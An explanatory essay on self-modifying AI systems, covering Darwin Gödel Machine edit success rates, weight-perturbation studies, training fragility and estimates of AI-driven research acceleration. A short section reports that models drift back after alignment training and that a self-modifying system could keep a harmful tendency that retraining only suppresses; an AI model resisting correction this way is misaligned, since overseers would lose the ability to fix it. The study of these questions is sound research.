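Rong He remarks that the higher share of working agents under self-editing resembles the evolution of mutational robustness. The conditions for it are in some ways better than in nature, because every child of the Darwin Gödel Machine carries an edit, whereas most offspring of a φ6 virus carry no harmful mutation. An agent whose edits work 55% of the time leaves 1.28 times as many working children as one whose edits work 43% of the time. The selection rule penalises agents with many working children, but each child can also become a parent, so the lineage still gains. However, 80 attempts leave little time for this advantage to build up.

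The other runs don't fit this explanation well. In one, the initial agent made every edit, but the archive and selection rule were the same. Sturdier code should have spread there too, yet the share of working children fell. Self-editing does not seem to be enough either, because agents in the run without an archive edited themselves and only 32.5% of their edits worked. Those agents also hardly improved at coding, which suggests that the editor's skill matters.

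The agents' tools may account for much of the difference. The initial agent's editing tool replaced entire files, so a one-line change could require the agent to reproduce hundreds of lines correctly. It could have made smaller changes through shell commands, but it may not have done so reliably. Replacing entire files would have become riskier if the agents' files grew over the run. Agents that edited themselves could use the more precise tools they had acquired, so their edits could have kept working even if the code had become more fragile.

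Researchers could separate the explanations by having early and late agents each edit both early and late code. Three simple hypotheses fit the 43% and 55% that Rong He found, but they predict different results for the two missing combinations.

| Explanation | Early editor, early code | Early editor, late code | Late editor, early code | Late editor, late code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code became sturdier | 43% | 55% | 43% | 55% |
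| The editor became better in general | 43% | 43% | 55% | 55% |
| The editor became better suited to its own code | 43% | 43% | 43% | 55% |

Judging by the run with the initial editor, the second figure might be as low as 23%, but that run's late agents came from a different lineage. A mixture of causes could also produce results between these patterns.

A full experiment would take agents from perhaps four points along each of several independent lineages and have each agent edit itself and all the others. All editors should use the same language model and work from the same list of proposals. Adding an outside editor with standard tools would help show whether late code is easier for anyone to modify or only for agents from the same lineage. Researchers should record how many abilities each edit breaks as well as whether the child works, since a working child can still be much worse than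 its parent. They could also delete, copy and swap random statements, as Schulte and colleagues did with ordinary programs, to measure the code's robustness without a skilled editor. Comparing only statements that the tests run would keep unused code from inflating the result.

Distinguishing 43% from 55% with 80% power would take about 270 attempts per combination, compared with about 33 for distinguishing 23% from 55%. At the prices Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025, a ten-task Polyglot test cost less than a dollar, so testing all four combinations with 270 attempts each would cost about $900, plus the cost of the edits. Several lineages are necessary because hundreds of edits to one lineage show only what happened in that lineage.

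### When the editor can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can improve at carrying out proposed changes, but the procedure that proposes them is fixed. In a related experiment, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that solves tasks and the part that edits the agent into one program and lets the editing part rewrite both. The tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

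On Polyglot, these agents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, improving from 8.4% to 26.7%. Their score at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71.0%, although part of this gain came from learning to answer in the required format. On a robotics task, their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the editing part was kept in its initial form, the final scores were only 0% on the paper task and 0.213 on the robotics task.

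Zhang and colleagues then took agents from those runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They transferred the solving part, the editing part, both or neither. The editing part was then held fixed while it made 50 attempts to improve the solving part. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

| Transferred from earlier runs | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
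|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Solving part only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Editing part only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved editor. Its advantage did not depend on working with the solver it had evolved alongside, which favours the second explanation in the earlier table over the third, at least for this system. The evolved editors had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory of what earlier changes had done. But the experiment does not test whether evolved code is harder to break, because it measured gains in accuracy rather than how often an edit broke the agent, and it started with solvers that scored about zero on the new task.

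When the editor could keep changing for 200 attempts, the advantage of beginning with transferred parts rather than from scratch shrank to three percentage points (64.0% versus 61.0%), a difference well within chance. The transferred editor gave the lineage a head start, but there is no clear sign that it made later improvement faster, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

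An editor that can rewrite itself can also damage its own ability to edit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) limits this danger by freezing the code that runs the whole process. The model can still rewrite its scaffold and the strategy it uses to rewrite the scaffold. The system gained 25.0 points on text adventures and 39.3 on simple navigation tasks, but it did not improve on the game NetHack, which was beyond the underlying model's ability.

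### What a higher share of working agents is worth

Even if self-editing agents became steadily easier to modify, the gain in working agents would be limited, as Rong He points out. If 43% of attempts work at first, 100 attempts give 43 working agents. If every attempt worked, they would give 100, about 2.3 times as many. The observed rise to 55% was only a small part of this possible gain.

The limit is this low because the archive keeps earlier versions. A failed edit uses up only one attempt, so ten working edits take about 23 attempts on average. Without stored copies, a lineage would have to make all ten edits without a failure, with a chance of 0.43¹⁰, or about one in 4,600. Raising the share of working edits to 100% would then make success thousands of times more likely.

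The gain in the best score also grows more slowly than the number of working agents. In the rough calculation above, the best of ten agents gained about 10 points. The best of 23 would gain about 12, so 2.3 times as many agents increase the gain by only a quarter. In the SWE-bench simulations, the median best score was seven points higher in the self-editing run than in the run with the initial editor. Most of this difference must come from the higher share of working agents, since the spread of edit effects was almost the same in both runs.

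The saving in money may be smaller still, because the system stops testing a broken agent after ten tasks. Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so ten cost about $58. If 43% of attempts work, there are 1.33 failures on average for each working agent, and testing the working agent and the failures costs about $427. If no attempt failed, the cost would be $350, or 18% less. Testing is most of the cost on Polyglot too, where Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put an edit at about $0.12 and a 50-task test at $6.00. They had a language model compare the code of new and existing agents before testing, and reached 35.1% on Polyglot after 30 edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 80 edits to reach 30.7%, although it used a different model to make them.

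The factor of 2.3 applies only to a system that starts at 43%. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports coding runs of Hyperagents in which typically only 5% of new agents qualified for full testing by solving at least four of ten preliminary tasks. A learned model that predicted the effects of edits raised this share to 45%. This requirement is stricter than retaining the ability to edit code, but the ninefold increase shows how much a system with a low success rate can gain. The gain came from better predictions about edits, so the agents' code may not have become any more robust to modification.

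### Choosing parents by their descendants

If some agents are better starting points than others, a search could favour them directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high scores, assuming that a better coder is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, the correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

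Their own system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 24 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 18 and 21, while agent B solves 21 and its children solve 27 and 30. A has the higher score, but its family has solved 35% of its tasks and B's family has solved 43%, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent. Harris's lineage exponent also evaluates a program by its line of descent. The system also rewards evolvability immediately, which natural selection rarely does.

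The pooled measure was a better predictor of the best descendant, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The calculation left out the branch containing the best descendant, so the measure did not include the result it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the SWE-bench correlation is 0.51, not far above the 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores.

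Wang and colleagues then gave both systems the same initial agent, the same models and 800 task evaluations.

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

The SWE-bench difference is two tasks out of 60, so it is weak evidence that the new way of choosing parents finds better agents. The saving in computing time is large, but part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel and from dropping weak agents sooner. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

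An agent can have successful descendants without being easy to modify. Children inherit most of their parent's code, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, when one parent scored ten points higher than another, its child typically scored about 6.5 points higher than the other's child. An agent's descendants may score well because they inherited good code, even if edits to them fail as often as edits to any other agent. To select for ease of modification, a search would have to compare children with their own parents and count the attempts that produced no working child.

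## How well do the weights of large models tolerate change?

The self-editing agents of the previous section changed only the scaffold around a frozen model. Weights, unlike code, can change by amounts so small that the model's answers usually stay the same. Training also computes a *gradient*, which random mutation of code lacks. The gradient gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error on its training data (its *loss*).

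The damage from a change depends on its size and on how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation for a model near the end of training, when the gradient is close to zero:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature.

If the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second. Halving the step cuts the increase in either direction to a quarter. A network can therefore be robust to changes in most directions and fragile in a few.

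The loss is also an average over many kinds of text, so a change that raises it slightly can still make the model better at some tasks, such as arithmetic.

### Improvement by random guessing

A *random weight perturbation* adds an independent random number to every weight. Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) applied such perturbations to Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, drawing the numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. They define *solution density* as the share of perturbations that raise a model's score on a task by at least a chosen margin.

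With a margin of zero, the density of improved versions near a model rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. It also rose with model size at larger margins, such as five percentage points. Gan and Isola compare finding an improvement near a small model to finding a needle in a haystack, and describe a large model as sitting in a thicket of improved versions.

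The rise from 0% to about 60% shows mainly that the noise ruined small models and left large ones working. A margin of zero also counts neutral changes, and because the models answered with some randomness, a perturbation with no real effect would match or beat the original about half the time. The rise therefore doesn't clearly show that robustness and evolvability increase together, which would differ from Wagner's finding that more robust RNA sequences had fewer new structures within one mutation.

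The improvements were also specialised. Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbations on seven tasks, from mathematics to chemistry, and those that helped most with one task tended to do worse on others. A system that kept a perturbation because it raised the score on one task would often get worse at other tasks.

To exploit the perturbations, Gan and Isola devised a method called RandOpt.

1. Make 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of the model.
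2. Score each copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Let all 50 answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

The search needs a million answers but no gradients. On Countdown, it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 58.4%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 35.3% and 32.6% with the same training computation. GRPO did better than the search at classifying chemical reactions (49.7%, compared with 42.3%).

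The comparison favours RandOpt because it used 50 votes per question, while the trained models gave one answer. Some of RandOpt's gain also came from better formatting. On GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of its accuracy came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions that the original model had got wrong.

Random perturbations to a network's weights seem able to improve it only after varied training. Gan and Isola trained a tiny network to continue several kinds of curves, such as waves and straight lines, and found that random perturbations could make it better at continuing straight lines. Perturbing an untrained network produced no good continuations. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so perturbations could not improve it.

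### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. A language model scores every candidate for the next word or word fragment before writing it. To create each version of the model, the team added a random number to each candidate's score and kept these numbers the same for every question. One version might slightly prefer "so" to "therefore", and another the reverse. They then selected the best 50 of 5,000 versions and let them vote, as in RandOpt.

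The table also includes a simpler method that takes 50 ordinary answers from the original model and returns the most common one, with no selection.

| Model and task | Original | Random weights | Random output scores | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
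| OLMo-3-7B, competition mathematics | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Changing the weights and changing the output scores gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. Voting alone was often nearly enough for the stronger model, while the weaker one benefited more from selection.

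The two kinds of noise act alike because a small change to the weights shifts the output scores almost in proportion to its size. A calculation that assumed exact proportionality reproduced 90% of the changes that noise of the usual size made to the model's choice of next word or fragment. At six times that size, it reproduced only 25%, so the proportionality holds only for small changes.

Individual perturbations helped much less than the vote. On Countdown, the best one raised OLMo-3-7B's score by 11 points on the questions used for selection but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck could account for most of the difference. If 2,000 equally good models had scores with a standard deviation of about three points, the best would score about ten points above average. On 200 new questions, the selected perturbations averaged 69.7%, random ones 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. Selected perturbations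 were therefore barely better than random ones, but adding noise to every weight left the model about as accurate as before, which is good evidence of robustness.

### How many neighbours are really better?

A self-improving system that passes on one set of weights needs a single better model, not an ensemble of 50. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) searched for one in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* They used the results of earlier trials to choose each new perturbation, and 200 trials generally did as well as 1,000 random ones. The table shows the selected model's average change in score, in percentage points.

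| Model size and task | On the selection questions | On new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Countdown | +19.8 | +4.2 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | +12.5 | +6.3 |
| 1.5 billion, competition mathematics | +5.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 billion, competition mathematics | +7.6 | −2.0 |

On competition mathematics, the search raised the models' scores on the questions used for selection but slightly lowered them on new questions. On GSM8K, using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised both the best and the worst results by about 2.5 points. Much better models can still exist near the original weights. One search on Countdown found a perturbation that scored 34.5% on new questions, compared with 15.5% for the original model, but later searches did not find that region again.

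Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the random search on 18 models. For each model and noise size, they made 300 perturbations, chose the 20 that did best on 32 questions, and tested these on 64 others. They called a perturbation an expert if it raised the model's score on the new questions by at least ten percentage points and the model still wrote fluently.

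On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had experts among the selected perturbations. On average, 20% of these perturbations were experts, but the share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B, 12% for the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, and at most 3% for ten models. With only 64 questions, a few perturbations may gain ten points by luck, so the evidence is clear for only eight models. Qwen3.6-27B's low share doesn't prove that it was less adaptable, because a model that already solves most of the problems has little room to gain ten points.

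Gröger and colleagues also tried nine behaviours, including copying the input and writing in bullet points, but found experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. To explain the difference, they trained a change to the weights that produced each behaviour and measured the region within which they could rescale or rotate that change before it lost half its effect. Random search found an expert in 17% of the combinations with the widest regions and in none of those with the narrowest. The three behaviours with the narrowest regions were answering in French, like a pirate and like a grumpy critic, and no model had an expert for any of them.

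Even a change that does improve a model at a task may only bring out an ability the model already has. Gröger and colleagues trained a *shift adapter*, which adds one fixed vector to each layer's internal state, whatever the input. Over 17 tasks, it raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as a standard fine-tuning method with roughly a hundred times as many trainable parameters. But in tests with made-up rules, the adapter learned a rule only if a simple calculation could already recover the answer from the unmodified model's internal state. On a rule based on counting vowels, its accuracy stayed near the 33% expected by chance, while a larger trained update reached 52% to 55% on two models.

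These later studies don't contradict the claim that large models tolerate small random changes to their weights. For some models and tasks, many nearby settings of the weights perform better than the original, but RandOpt's success is weak evidence for this because random output scores do about as well. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure in the weights, and their language experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters. For recursive self-improvement, it matters more whether nearby weights would give the model new abilities. Gan and Isola leave that question open, and their gains levelled off as models and searches grew.

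### Longer training can make weights fragile

A model can become more capable and more fragile at the same time. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version was up to three percentage points worse at following them and about two points worse on several general benchmarks.

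Springer and colleagues then trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added noise of a fixed size to their weights. The noise did more damage to models that had been trained longer. The following made-up figures show how this damage can eventually outweigh the benefit of training.

| Training | Loss before the change | Damage from the change | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
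| Short | 3.50 | 0.10 | 3.60 |
| Medium | 3.30 | 0.15 | 3.45 |
| Long | 3.20 | 0.35 | 3.55 |

The long-trained model is the best until something changes it. Larger changes bring the turning point forward.

Springer and colleagues did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That was only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. If this ratio determines the turning point, which these experiments do not establish, the larger model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. Tolerance may therefore increase with model size but decrease with longer training, which would reconcile these results with the greater tolerance of Gan and Isola's larger models.

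The length of training may not be the main cause. Towards the end of training, developers usually reduce the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step. Large steps tend to push a model out of sharply curved valleys, while small ones let it settle into them. In simple forms of training, the highest curvature stays around 2 divided by the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth allows ten times the curvature.

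*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found a similar pattern in real language models. The paper measured sharpness by adding noise to the weights and seeing how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. The amount the model forgot during later fine-tuning rose at the same point.

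The timing suggests a causal link, but Rofin and colleagues say they cannot strictly claim one. Springer's small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained longer were more fragile, so the final rate alone can't explain the difference. But the longer runs also included more steps at low rates.

### Tolerance can be trained

Watts and colleagues tested whether training with *sharpness-aware minimisation* would make models less fragile. This method first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This trains the model to perform well across a small neighbourhood of weights, not just at a single point.

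After a 60-million-parameter model learned to write code, its loss on general text rose by about 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 with standard training. Both versions learned the new task equally well, so the smaller rise was not due to learning less. Watts and colleagues also compared models that had been equally good before fine-tuning. The model trained with this method still forgot less, so its advantage was not due to having had less training.

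The method takes about twice as much computation per step, but using it only near the end of training preserved much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues applied it to a one-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens, after the model had trained on 4 trillion. Compared with a model given standard training for the same final stage, this model forgot 31% less after learning mathematics. Storing each weight in four bits to save memory also did 40% less damage.

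Before these changes, the more tolerant small models usually performed no better than the standard ones and sometimes slightly worse. Developers who choose training settings by the performance of the unmodified model will therefore tend to miss the gain in tolerance. The trade-off resembles survival of the flattest, in which slower but more robust programs outcompeted faster ones when mutations were frequent. A small initial loss of performance is easier to justify in a system that is likely to change its weights often.

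### Repeated changes

A model that tolerates one change may not tolerate a long series of them. By the approximation at the start of this section, 100 equal steps in unrelated directions with the same curvature do about 100 times the damage of one, because the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. If all the steps point the same way, the distance is 100 times as large and the damage 10,000 times as large, as long as the approximation holds.

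*Knowledge editing* changes individual facts in a model by directly adjusting some of its weights, and the damage from repeated edits can accumulate. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues repeatedly edited the same models with two knowledge-editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. They reported that the models gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly after enough edits.

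*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) describes SEAL, which comes closer to self-modification. The model writes its own training material, updates its weights on it, and learns from the results to write more useful material. As it trained on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. SEAL's training rewarded each update for what it added, with no penalty for forgetting, so this result doesn't show that self-generated updates must cause forgetting. The household agents described earlier had a stricter test for accepting updates, and the largest of them kept only one weight edit in four nights.

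### When the change is a correction

Tolerance of change is less welcome when developers want to remove a harmful behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Jiaming Ji and colleagues reported in 2024 that a comparatively small amount of further training can undo much of the effect of alignment training, and that models tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

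The same property can protect faults as well as abilities. Sharpness-aware training helped models keep what they had learned from general text while they learned something new. Watts and colleagues measured this only through loss and benchmark scores, but unwanted behaviors learned from the same text might also persist. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones, so such models may be easier both to correct and to damage.

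If a self-modifying system acquired a harmful tendency early and later became more tolerant of change, retraining might suppress the tendency without removing it. Restoring weights from before the tendency appeared would be more reliable, but it would also discard every later improvement.

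## What does this imply for the pace of self-improvement?

A system that tolerates more of its own changes, whether to code or to weights, wastes fewer attempts. But wasted attempts are only one influence on its pace. For a system that tests its edits and keeps the good ones,

progress per month = attempts × viable share × useful share × mean gain.

The viable share is the proportion of attempts that produce viable modifications. The useful share is the proportion of viable modifications that help and are kept by the acceptance test, and the mean gain is the average improvement from a useful modification. An agent might make 200 attempts a month with a viable share of 43%, the same share as in the early part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run. If 5% of the viable modifications are useful and each of those adds half a point, the agent gains 200 × 0.43 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.15 points a month.

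| Factor | Value | Ceiling | Most it could multiply the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 200 | none fixed | no fixed limit |
| Viable share | 43% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Useful share | 5% | 100% | 20 |
| Mean gain | 0.5 points | none fixed | no fixed limit |

Robustness mainly raises the viable share, which can grow at most 2.3-fold, as Rong He pointed out. Better proposals raise the useful share, which also has a ceiling but often starts much further below it. Computing power limits the number of attempts, and the mean gain depends on what remains to be discovered. Neither the number of attempts nor the mean gain can grow forever, but both could in principle grow many times over.

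The equation leaves out harmful edits that pass an imperfect test. Robustness reduces that loss too.

### Why removing a brake is not enough

A higher viable share speeds a system up once, but the pace keeps rising only if each gain makes the next one quicker. Suppose each gain makes the system 20% faster at research. If every gain takes 30% more work than the one before, it takes 1.3/1.2 ≈ 1.08 times as long. If it takes only 10% more work, it takes 0.92 times as long. The table shows how many months the first three gains would take.

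| Viable share | Each gain takes 30% more work | Each gain takes 10% more work |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 10, 10.8, 11.7 | 10, 9.2, 8.4 |
| 100% | 4.3, 4.7, 5.0 | 4.3, 3.9, 3.6 |

Making every attempt viable shortens every wait between improvements by the same factor, but a lineage that was slowing down still slows down. Acceleration lasts only if the size of gains, the number of attempts or the quality of proposals grows faster than the difficulty of the next step.

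Robustness could still greatly affect the date. In the right-hand column, the waits shrink steadily enough that their total would never exceed 120 months, however many there were, or 52 months if every attempt were viable. No real system could continue the series indefinitely, but a lineage that was already accelerating would reach any given level in less than half the time if every attempt were viable.

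### Steady, delayed and fading progress

The same equation can produce very different patterns of improvement. Here are three systems that each make 200 attempts a month, with a useful share of 5% and an initial gain of half a point per useful edit. In the first, a constant 43% of attempts are viable. In the second, 1% are viable for the first two years and all are viable after that. In the third, every attempt is viable, but the mean gain falls by 10% a month.

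| Total points gained after | Steady | Plateau, then jump | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26 | 0.6 | 36 |
| 24 months | 52 | 1.2 | 46 |
| 36 months | 77 | 61 | 49 |

The third system never breaks itself. It leads after a year but finishes last, and it could run forever without gaining more than 50 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's falling gains per generation most resemble this pattern, although its run was short. The second system would look like a failure for two years, and its sudden rise would come entirely from robustness. After that rise, however, it improves at a constant five points a month.

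### Waiting for a rare exit

Plateaus and jumps are common in simulated evolution. In 1998 Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster simulated a population of RNA molecules, selecting for those whose folded shape was closest to that of a transfer RNA. The population approached the target in sudden steps, separated by long periods when its shapes hardly improved although its sequences kept changing.

Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell studied the same pattern in strings of binary digits, where the score rises only when a whole block of digits is correct. With ten digits in a block, 1,023 of the 1,024 settings add nothing to the score. A lineage that flips one digit of the block at a time needs a little over a thousand flips on average to find the remaining setting, and its score stays the same until then. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen call such exits from a constant score *portals*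 in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*.

How long a population takes to reach a fitter genotype depends on what stands in the way. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) distinguishes two obstacles. At an *entropy barrier*, the population can drift freely over a neutral network of equally fit genotypes, but it has to search much of the network because few of those genotypes lead to a fitter one. At a *fitness barrier*, every route passes through less fit genotypes. If these intermediates leave no descendants, all the necessary mutations have to occur in one offspring. With 1,000 individuals and a chance of one in a thousand for each mutation, two mutations take about 1,000 generations and three take about a million.

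Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found that the time a population takes to cross a fitness barrier depends far more on the number of mutations needed than on how unfit the intermediate genotypes are. Crossing an entropy barrier, where the population drifts among equally fit genotypes until it finds a rare route to a fitter one, is orders of magnitude faster. A trapped population will therefore usually escape along such a neutral path if there is one. An AI that modifies itself can also narrow a fitness barrier by making several changes at once, because it then passes through fewer intermediate versions.

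Researchers have disagreed about the effect of population size. According to *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution*, a larger population evolves faster while it is adapting but more slowly during stasis. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield argue that a single lineage has to cross the barrier, not the whole population as some models assume, so more individuals and more mutations shorten the wait. But doubling the population at an entropy barrier need not halve the wait, presumably because related individuals search much the same region. A laboratory that ran a thousand copies of one agent might have the same problem.

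In these examples, the population jumps because it finds something better. *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* describes a case closer to a jump caused by robustness. In its model, every mutation is either neutral or strongly harmful, so there is no better genotype to find. Average fitness still rises in steps, as lineages discover regions with more neutral neighbours and lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations.

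*On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* (2018) describes how a population moves from one such region to a better-connected one. For instance, in RNA of length 30, a settled population might have on average 27 neutral neighbours out of 90 in one region and 45 in another. If every offspring mutates once, 30% survive in the first region and 50% in the second. A mutant that reaches the second region may take thousands of generations to appear, but the number of its descendants relative to the rest of the population then grows 1.67-fold each generation. Unless they die out early, they make up half of a population of 1,000 after about 14 generations.

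Such a jump is abrupt but limited. If 30% of offspring survive at first, the number of survivors can rise at most 3.3-fold, and none of them can do anything new.

### AI development as it stands

The populations in these models have no one to repair them. In AI development today, the system that improves is a whole company, including its models, researchers, computers and tests. Version control stores exact copies of earlier code, while tests and human reviewers stop many bad changes before they spread.

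Two assessments from late 2026 give an idea of how fast one such organisation is improving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. In September, the company estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

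IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from below 1% in February. AI leads a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. To measure this, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely alone.

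Claude models therefore did the work, investigated it and rated it, although Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators. The share of the work they do also doesn't directly measure how much faster the work goes. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Like the viable share, this share cannot exceed 100%, but its effect on the pace could be much larger as the last human tasks disappear, although experiments would still take time.

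METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of improvement directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

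METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks.

| How METR measured the acceleration | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
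| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

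Anthropic counts acceleration as "dramatic" if the pace is at least double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

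These figures fit neither a plateau nor fading gains, and they don't show a clear jump either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single step at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend. The unreleased models make a general acceleration much more likely.

In an earlier acceleration, new training methods seem to have made the gains larger, and robustness had no obvious role. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's index is based, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

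### Why robustness may not be the limit

Computing power may affect the pace of self-improvement more than broken changes do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else became faster, the eightfold increase would raise the researcher's output by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

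Experiments also need computers. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

By this rule, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take a 3.5-fold increase in productivity, and a hundredfold increase would make research about 13 times as fast. Each tripling of compute, which Kwa says happens every year, multiplies the pace by about 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusions.

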